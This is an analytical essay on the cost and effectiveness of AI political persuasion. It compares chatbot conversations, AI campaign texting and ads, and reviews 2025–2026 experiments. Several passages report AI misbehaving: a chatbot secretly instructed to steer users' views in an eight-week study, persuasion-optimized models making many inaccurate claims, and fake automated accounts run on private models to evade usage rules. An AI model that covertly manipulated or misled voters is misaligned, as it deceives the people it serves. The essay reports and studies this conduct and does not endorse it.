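For the chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk to it, and 55 people typed at least one statement. The ads therefore cost $3.63 per conversation, and the computing for the chatbot's replies added 5 cents. If 5 percent of those people changed their position, as in the survey:

$3.68 / 0.05 = $74 per persuaded voter

AI accounts for $1 of the $74. The other $73 goes to finding someone willing to talk, and that cost would remain even if the AI were free.

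The researchers also tried paying people. An ad that offered a $1 gift card brought in 102 conversations at $2.64 each, or $53 per persuaded voter. On Prolific, a conversation cost about $2.39 including the participant's payment, which gives $48. The paper appeared in the Journal of Experimental Political Science in 2026 with almost the same range, $48 to $75, as reported by Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

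### The discount behind the result

Chatbots appear cheaper than ads in these figures because Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad keeps 1 percent of its survey effect and a chatbot conversation keeps all of it. The table shows both costs recalculated with other shares.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Ads, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert guess) | $100 | $4,780–$7,360 |
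| 14% (median guess) | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% (highest guess) | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% (no discount) | $1 | $48–$74 |

The paper compares the ad figure in the first row with the chatbot figures in the last. Within any one row, ads are about 48 to 74 times cheaper, because the survey effect is the same but a view costs 5 cents and a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68. If ads keep more than about 2 percent of their effect, they are cheaper than every chatbot method in the study, even if the conversations keep all of theirs.

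There is good reason to discount conversations less than ads. Much of the experts' 86 percent discount covers viewers who don't pay attention to an ad. Someone who clicks on an invitation and types a reply is paying attention, and the campaign has already paid to recruit them. Applying the full discount to the conversation would count some of the loss from inattention twice.

The estimate is still too generous if it doesn't discount the chatbot's effect. The researchers counted anyone who typed at least one statement, whereas the median survey participant took four turns. In the gift-card test, 29 of the 102 people stopped after one statement, and counting only the other 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73. The researchers also compared transcripts and found that survey participants engaged more than people who came through Meta. People who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot may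 also hold firmer opinions than average, or already agree with its position.

The ad figure also has weaknesses. The 5 pp effect that lasted five weeks came from the three-minute video. The second experiment used real ads but measured their effect only immediately, so nobody knows how much of it would have lasted. On the other hand, in Google's own data these ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the $50 in the calculation. Both columns also show the cost of changing someone's opinion on a policy, and changing their vote for a candidate may be harder.

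The median guess for ads seems more reasonable than the lowest one, and by that estimate ads are much cheaper than AI conversations. Better AI could narrow the gap, but to match an ad at $7 per persuaded voter, a $2.39 conversation would have to persuade a third of the people who had it, and the effect would have to last for weeks.

### How many people will talk to a chatbot

Recruiting people one conversation at a time also limits the size of a campaign. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the researchers estimate that talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the gift-card ad and 73 of them, or 0.9 percent, had a conversation of at least two statements. Showing that ad to 130 million people, roughly half of American adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes nationwide, and would cost a little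 over $4 million at the prices in the test. Chen and colleagues regard 57,000 as a likely upper limit, because people tend to respond more to a university than to other sponsors.

The chatbot loses nearly all of its advantage in persuasion because few people who see an invitation to talk to it accept. If 0.9 percent of people talk to it and 5 percent of those change their minds, the invitation gains about 4 votes for every 10,000 people who see it. An ordinary ad gains 5 per 10,000 on the researchers' pessimistic assumption and 70 per 10,000 on the experts' median estimate. YouTube estimated that a month of ads could reach 42 million people, so ordinary ads would gain 21,000 votes on the pessimistic assumption and about 294,000 on the median estimate.

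The campaign could buy more ads next month, but each round would probably change fewer minds. Most people who ignored the invitation to chat would probably ignore it again.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can text voters directly without outbidding other advertisers. In 2026, campaigns combined mass texting with AI that could answer the replies. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes one such service, Convos, which sets up an AI agent using the candidate's biography, platform and events, supplied by the campaign. Voters receive a short starter text, and the agent talks to anyone who answers. Humans write and send the first message in almost all cases, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Convos says its agent replies within 30 seconds in any language.

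The clearest example is Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, in which Defend Our Courts, a group backing the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reported that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9 percent. Vector Political, another AI texting firm, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The firm also said 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both figures can be true if many responses are too brief to count as a conversation, or if the firm texts the same people several times.

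A campaign has to send about 100 texts to get one conversation. At an assumed price of 3 cents a text and the Wisconsin reply rate, the texts cost $3.30 per conversation, close to the $3.63 that Chen and colleagues paid for Meta ads. At 1 cent a text, a conversation would cost $1.15 including the AI. If 5 percent of those people changed their minds, each persuaded voter would cost $23, still more than persuading a voter with an ad would cost by the experts' median guess.

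Taylor won easily, so the texts can't have decided the race. If the 10,000 conversations had been as persuasive as those in the survey, they would have moved about 500 votes. Each text also mentioned Taylor's record and asked whether the voter had questions about it, so the texts may have had some effect on the 99 percent who didn't answer, though at best about as much as a very short ad.

Campaigns have other reasons to pay for these conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that an agent can hold thousands of them in a day and record what voters care about. It describes how Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who called himself "personally pretty against AI", still used it to reach more voters than his staff and volunteers could. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, also stressed how much campaigns could learn by listening.

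By July, Convos was working with about 50 campaigns, up from 10 the year before. The total number of campaigns using AI texting is unclear, partly because the firms say many clients don't want publicity. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Some established texting companies have avoided AI. The head of Peerly said he thought using AI to talk to voters was unethical, and Scale to Win, which serves progressive groups, worried about what a bot might say in a candidate's voice.

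Cheap texting also makes voters' attention harder to get. A Cleveland voter told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and that they make her "super, super annoyed." Jessica Alter of the Democratic-leaning nonprofit Tech for Campaigns said political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. Each sender pays only for its own messages, but the annoyance lowers the response to everyone's. In the formula, a fall in d leads campaigns to send more, which lowers a, so the cost of reaching one attentive voter may hardly change. AI can improve the conversation that follows a reply, but it doesn't give voters a reason to open the first text.

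### Automated accounts

Posting on social media is free, so automated accounts avoid the cost of delivering messages. An operator could run thousands of accounts that post and argue like ordinary users, with AI writing every word. Chen and colleagues didn't test this method, but they acknowledged that flooding social media might be cheaper than recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

The operator would still have to find an audience. A platform's ranking system determines who sees a post, and a new account with no followers starts with almost no readers. Replying to popular posts partly gets around this, but it makes the accounts easier for the platform to spot and remove. The main expenses would therefore be building up accounts and replacing lost ones. AI suppliers can add to these expenses by restricting how their models are used. Anthropic forbids using Claude to run deceptive political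 campaigns or create fake content to influence politics, and it uses automated systems to look for violations. Its rules don't apply to an operator who downloads a model and runs it privately.

There are no good figures on how many real voters such accounts reach or persuade, so their cost per persuaded voter is unknown. It could be well below that of ads if the accounts last and people believe them.

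### Conversations that voters start

When a voter opens a chatbot and asks about an election, nobody has to pay for an ad or a text to get their attention, so the only cost left is computing. At 5 cents a conversation and an effect of 5 percentage points, that comes to $1 per persuaded voter.

These conversations were a small part of chatbot use for most of 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, analyzed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, concerned elections or voting, and 5.75 percent fell into a much wider category that included public policy and social issues. Only about 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for. That is at most about 25 conversations in the sample, so the share is very uncertain.

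Conversations about politics increase quickly when people are about to vote. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's data to compare eight states that held primaries in May 2026 with 22 that voted later. The primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about a fifth, from roughly half a percent. The analysis predicted a share of about 0.7 percent in November. The actual increase was far larger, though Anthropic measured it differently. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, ten times the share in the October post. In 2024 the share reached just over 1 percent in the weeks before the election, although that figure included businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface.

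Free Systems found that people use Claude mostly for work and schoolwork, so they may use other chatbots more often for politics. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

Most people who discuss politics with AI want facts. In the spring data, 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and around the midterms most people asked Anthropic's model how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters hear little from campaigns and one answer could have more influence.

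A campaign can't buy these conversations the way it buys airtime. It can publish material online and hope that chatbots draw on it, but the company that builds a chatbot decides how it answers.

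## How far AI persuasion moves voters

The estimate that a chatbot costs a campaign $74 per persuaded voter comes from a single 2025 study of policy opinions. Researchers have since tested whether newer models can change people's choice of candidate and political actions as well as their opinions. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. When a 2026 field experiment let people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, the effect was about a tenth as large.

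### Choosing between candidates

People can change their minds about a policy and still vote as they always have. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, therefore tested AI persuasion on candidate choice in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, described in Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers asked 2,306 citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then had each of them talk with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

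About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. A person could move that far without coming close to switching candidates. Voting intentions moved less. People who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot. The corresponding gap for Trump was 2.2 points. These gaps compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either chatbot alone. During the conversation, intentions to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

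The same comparison showed much larger gaps abroad. In Canada they were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Americans may have been harder to persuade because most had known Trump as a politician for nearly a decade. All these figures are based on how people said they would vote if the election were held that day.

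Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from their use of facts. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its gain in voting intentions fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. An AI fact-checker rated the pro-Trump chatbot's claims 22.5 points less accurate than the pro-Harris chatbot's on a 100-point scale, and Lin and colleagues found the same gap in 12 other models. A panel balanced between Democrats and Republicans generally agreed with the fact-checker, so bias in the fact-checker is unlikely to explain the gap.

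### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 AI models on 707 political issues to find out which features matter for persuasion. The experiments drew 76,977 responses from UK adults, some of whom had more than one conversation. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, is also a lead author of two later studies discussed here.

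The average chatbot moved people 9.4 points toward its side. That does not mean 9.4 percent of people changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 35 on the scale still disagrees. The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions, and the table shows how many points each change added.

| What changed | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 |
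| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The persuasion training that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the most expensive model, but it does need data on which conversations worked.

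Using personal information to tailor messages to each voter added little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, but larger experiments did find a benefit. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 6.9 points for a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5, and an effect 3.6 points larger for a conversation with the same model. Their larger sample makes a real benefit from conversation more likely than not.

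The main difference between strong and weak persuaders was the number of checkable claims they made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

As the chatbots made more claims, the claims became less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81 percent of claims as accurate across all the conversations. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent as accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every feature optimized for persuasion would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

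Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run short of well-supported ones. If so, a campaign could spread false claims unintentionally by choosing the chatbot that is most persuasive in tests.

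### Newer models against campaign ads

Unlike these experiments, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a real campaign ad in the same sample. In August 2025, 12,988 people on Prolific either watched an unrelated video, watched a 30-to-60-second ad arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or discussed the issue with one of four chatbots. The ad raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The team's earlier study, which used older Claude models, had found no such advantage for chatbots.

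On the minimum wage, the chatbots gained 13.6 points against an estimated 5.9 for an ad. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the ad blank, so the researchers took its effect from their earlier study and adjusted for differences between the samples. The chatbots were about one and a half to two and a half times as persuasive as the ads, but a conversation costs a campaign roughly 50 times as much as an ad view.

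In November 2025 the same researchers tested newer models on 6,157 people, with the models arguing against each participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect on answers, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. The chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position, but the researchers could not tell whether the models argued that side better or the people hearing it were more open to persuasion.

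These results also complicate the idea that facts are what persuade people. An instruction to argue with facts, copied word for word from the 2025 experiments, cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 but slightly raised Claude's. Across the conversations, how far people moved was linked to whether the chatbot urged them to take some concrete action, but not to heavy use of sources and numbers. The researchers did not randomly assign these habits, so the chatbot may have suggested action because a participant was receptive. Campaigns would have to test each new model, because an instruction that makes one more persuasive can make another less so.

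### AI against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns also persuade through people, and a skilled person might do better than a short video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 members of the public. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten statements about UK policy, then chatted in real time with an AI model or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

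The researchers gave the human persuaders many advantages. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in the job.

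| Human persuaders | Movement compared with the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their 1.0-point gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters is based only on the AI's results in the same experiment. By the same comparison, its lead over the uncoached debaters had been 6.0 points. When the researchers estimated each human's effect separately, nobody stood out as more persuasive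 than the AI.

The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' length and wait as long as they did, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

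The format probably hurt the humans. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, though a campaign worker could do both. A canvasser at the door also speaks much faster than people type. The contest shows that AI beats experts at typed conversation between strangers, but the result may not hold for persuasion by friends, doctors or others whom voters already trust.

A paid study participant may read six replies of nearly 300 words, but a voter answering a campaign text on a phone may not. If the AI has to keep its messages short, these results suggest that it persuades about as well as a coached champion debater. That would still be useful to a campaign, because the AI could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

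### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion helps a campaign only if the person acts on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes made them more likely to sign than a chat about a neutral topic did, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

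The chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies increased them by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to turn out its own supporters than to convert opponents, and experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this.

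The comparison with human experts ended with a similar test. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people another £1 and detected no effect from either conversation.

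Voting takes more effort than signing a petition or donating pennies, and the US election experiment found only small gains in people's stated likelihood of voting. Each chatbot raised that likelihood among its candidate's supporters by about 2 points out of 100 more than the rival chatbot did. Most of the gain came from people who weren't already certain to vote.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. A similar share remained after five weeks in the earlier tuition experiment with Claude. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the contest with expert humans in September 2026, when 2,782 people rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from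 7.3 to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero.

The AI was still 1.5 points ahead, so its influence did not fade faster than the humans'. But a persuasive conversation in January would have little effect left by a November election. Campaigns would have to hold the conversations in the last few weeks, when everyone else is also competing for voters' attention, or hold them repeatedly. It is unclear whether a second or third conversation restores the effect or adds to it.

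### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) left that partly to chance in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot app with web search and voice features like ChatGPT's, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the app, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

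One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The researchers secretly told a second group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per session, and only when the topic came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The last group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. The researchers chose this issue because few Americans hold firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects.

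Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are), and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote on a ballot measure. Covert persuasion changed about 1 percent of those votes, and the open conversation changed 21 percent. The 1 percent could easily be zero, since its margin of error ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

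Velez and colleagues explain the gap by splitting persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Paid survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, so they measure only whether participants accept it.

The chatbot's message failed to reach many people in the covert group. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested questions about money on the home screen, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the topic.

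If that were the whole explanation, people who did hear the argument would have moved as far as people in the open conversation. Assignment to the covert group raised the share who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share estimates the effect on the people who heard it only because of the assignment:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The open conversation was still about five times as persuasive. Failure to receive the message therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and weaker acceptance of the message explains the rest. The covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to make its argument heard it more than twice as often as people whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded.

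Part of that fivefold difference may arise because the effects of persuasion fade. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while some of the covert messages were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose last chance to receive a covert message came within a day of the survey, the effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. When the last chance came within a week, the effect was 0.087 SD. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

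An earlier test in the same app supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. When people were required to discuss the topic, the chatbot had several times the influence it had in the main experiment, where it could promote its view only if the conversation gave it an opportunity.

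Persuasion was easier in the main experiment than it would normally be because participants earned money for using the app, and their views would probably have been firmer on a more familiar issue or in a heated election. It was also harder in some ways, because the instruction was restrained to avoid suspicion, the models had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. People in the covert group were still slightly more likely to feel that the app was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it, so any company that tried this on its users would be taking a commercial risk.

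The experiment also doesn't show what a campaign's own chatbot would achieve. A company can slip arguments into conversations its users have already started. A campaign has to invite voters to talk, usually openly, and then persuade those who accept. Its problem is mostly getting voters to talk, because those who do get something close to the open conversation.

### Voters' dislike of AI outreach

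The invitation itself may put people off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to contact them, using either a human or an AI chatbot, to either inform or persuade them.

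People rated the AI version less acceptable than the human one, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also thought worse of the organization behind it, by about half a point in each country. They saw a campaign meant to persuade as a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds than one meant to inform, by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK.

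Using AI did not make people less willing to take part, although willingness was low in every case, averaging under 4 on the seven-point scale. The harm is therefore mainly to the sender's reputation. Participants were judging a description, and someone chatting with a helpful agent might feel differently. In the earlier tuition experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. A campaign could win over some of the people who reply while irritating far more people who don't, and surveying only those who reply would miss that irritation.

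### The case that mass persuasion stays hard

Sceptics think AI will face the same obstacles as every earlier tool of mass persuasion. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to notice a political message, but their views are hard to change. People whose views are easier to change tend to avoid politics, so they rarely hear the message. Velez and colleagues expect the same of chatbots, because the users who bring up politics are probably the most engaged. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose work shows how persuasive AI can be, also doubt that it removes the limits set by existing attitudes and scarce attention. Field experiments on ordinary campaigning have often found small effects, which gives the sceptics some support.

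In the US election experiment, each chatbot gained votes for its own candidate. If both sides in a real campaign used such chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might cancel out, although a side with better access to voters would keep an advantage.

The argument that AI will have limited effects on voters is stronger on whether people will receive its messages than on whether they will accept them, because in experiments AI has moved many people who disagreed with it. In the contest with human experts, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Getting voters' attention also matters less in some races than in others. Voters know little about many judicial candidates and ballot measures and already ask chatbots for help with them, so a persuasive answer could reach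 people with weakly held views when they want one.

### What would change the picture

The effect of AI on an election depends mostly on how many voters have a real conversation with it. In the basic-income experiment, an open conversation changed about one answer in five. At that rate, moving the result by one percentage point would take such conversations with around 5 percent of voters just before they vote. If the conversations took place a month earlier and about 40 percent of the effect survived, it would take around 12 percent of voters. A vote for a familiar candidate would probably be harder to change, so the real threshold is likely higher. By comparison, 0.9 percent of the people who received campaign texts in Wisconsin's 2026 court election replied.

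Voters could close that gap themselves by asking chatbots about politics. Election questions on Claude.ai rose sharply on Election Day 2026, though most users wanted facts. If many more people asked whom to vote for, or if a chatbot they relied on openly took a side, estimates from paid experiments would better predict effects in real elections.

A campaign could also produce better evidence on whether its chatbot persuades voters by randomly assigning the people who reply to either a persuasive chatbot or one that only answers factual questions, then surveying both groups a few weeks later. Comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't would make an effect much harder to detect, because so few people accept. With the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin, a test that randomized only those who replied could detect an effect of about 3 percentage points if all of them answered the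 survey.

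## What campaign money buys

Political scientists have spent decades measuring what campaigns get for the money they spend persuading voters. Their findings test a premise of the equality argument, that money buys influence over political outcomes. Most of this research concerns votes, though money may also buy access to officials. The findings also help predict what near-free persuasion would do, because making a message cheaper changes little if the message hardly works.

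### Why big spenders usually win

The candidate who spends more usually wins, but this makes money look more powerful than it is, because donors prefer likely winners. Incumbents' spending, by contrast, can look useless or even harmful, because a senator in a safe seat has little reason to raise money, while one who might lose raises and spends all he can.

Suppose each $1 million adds half a percentage point to an incumbent's vote share. A senator who would get 65 percent without campaigning spends $1 million and gets 65.5 percent. Another, who would get 50 percent, spends $5 million and gets 52.5 percent. Someone who compared the two would conclude that the extra $4 million lowered the second senator's share by 13 points, when it actually raised it by 2.

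Early studies of Congress typically found that challengers' spending had a large effect and incumbents' spending had little. These distortions could produce that pattern even if a dollar did exactly as much for both. To remove them, Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, studied House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. In simplified form, each result depends on three things:

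vote share = candidates and district + b × spending + passing events

In a rematch the candidates and the district are the same, so subtracting one election from the other removes them:

change in vote share = b × change in spending + change in passing events

The number b is the effect of spending. Levitt's estimate of b for challengers was about a tenth of what earlier studies had found, and he concluded that spending has an extremely small effect on election results, no matter who spends the money.

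Subtraction can't remove the effects of events between the two elections that change both money and votes. If a challenger's party becomes more popular, she will raise more money and win more votes, which would make her money look too effective, and her true b would be even smaller than Levitt's estimate. An incumbent who gets into trouble will spend more and win fewer votes, so the method could miss a real benefit of his spending. Rematches also differ from other races because many voters have already heard of the challenger.

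Gerber (1998), in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes*, disagreed about incumbents. He used a different method, instrumental variables, which relies only on differences in spending that are unrelated to how well a candidate is doing. He found that incumbents' spending does win Senate elections, and inferred that many more incumbents might lose if budgets were equal.

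### What one ad does in a survey

Donors and candidates choose where campaign money goes, which makes its effects hard to isolate. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a message. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans, run from March to November 2016. Participants watched one or two presidential ads from that week's campaign, or a car insurance ad, and then gave their views of the candidates. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally.

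Campaigns run similar tests themselves but rarely publish them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses the full archive of a testing company, Swayable, covering 617 ads by Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. Campaigns couldn't withhold their failures, so the averages avoid the usual bias toward publishing successes. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 points in the 2018 down-ballot races (those for lower offices), 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 1.2 points in the 2020 down-ballot races. These effects were measured right after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in real campaigns.

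Some ads worked much better than others. In the 2018 races, the ads' true effects averaged 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the 2020 presidential race, they averaged 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in 2020, though political scientists and consultants have many theories about what makes an ad work, such as a negative message, new facts or ordinary people speaking. A campaign therefore has to test its ads to find the good ones.

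AI could make selecting the best ads more valuable by supplying more to choose from. If the ads' effects follow a bell curve, the best of five ads is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 100 is about 2.5.

| Race | Average ad (pp) | Best of 5 (pp) | Best of 100 (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 2020 president | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

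The last two columns are upper limits because they assume that testing always finds the best ad, which would take a very large sample, and that 100 AI-written versions differ as much as ads by separate campaigns do. Even on those assumptions, the best of 100 presidential ads moves fewer people than an average ad did in the 2018 races.

Hewitt and colleagues ran simulations in which a campaign did best by spending more than 10 percent of its media budget on testing ads. They concluded that testing increases the influence of money, because a better ad is worth more to a campaign that can afford to show it to millions of people.

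### Contact with real voters

In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts a random selection of the voters on its list, and researchers compare them with the voters it didn't contact. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies, most of them field experiments, with nine of their own. The studies covered mail, phone calls, and visits from canvassers, and a smaller number covered television and online ads.

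In the last two months before a general election, contact changed the choice of about one voter in 800, or 0.13 percentage points. The margin of error ran from a loss of 0.29 points to a gain of 0.55, or about one voter in 175 at the upper end. Opponents' replies cannot explain the small effect, because opponents did not know which voters the researchers had picked and so could not direct replies at them alone.

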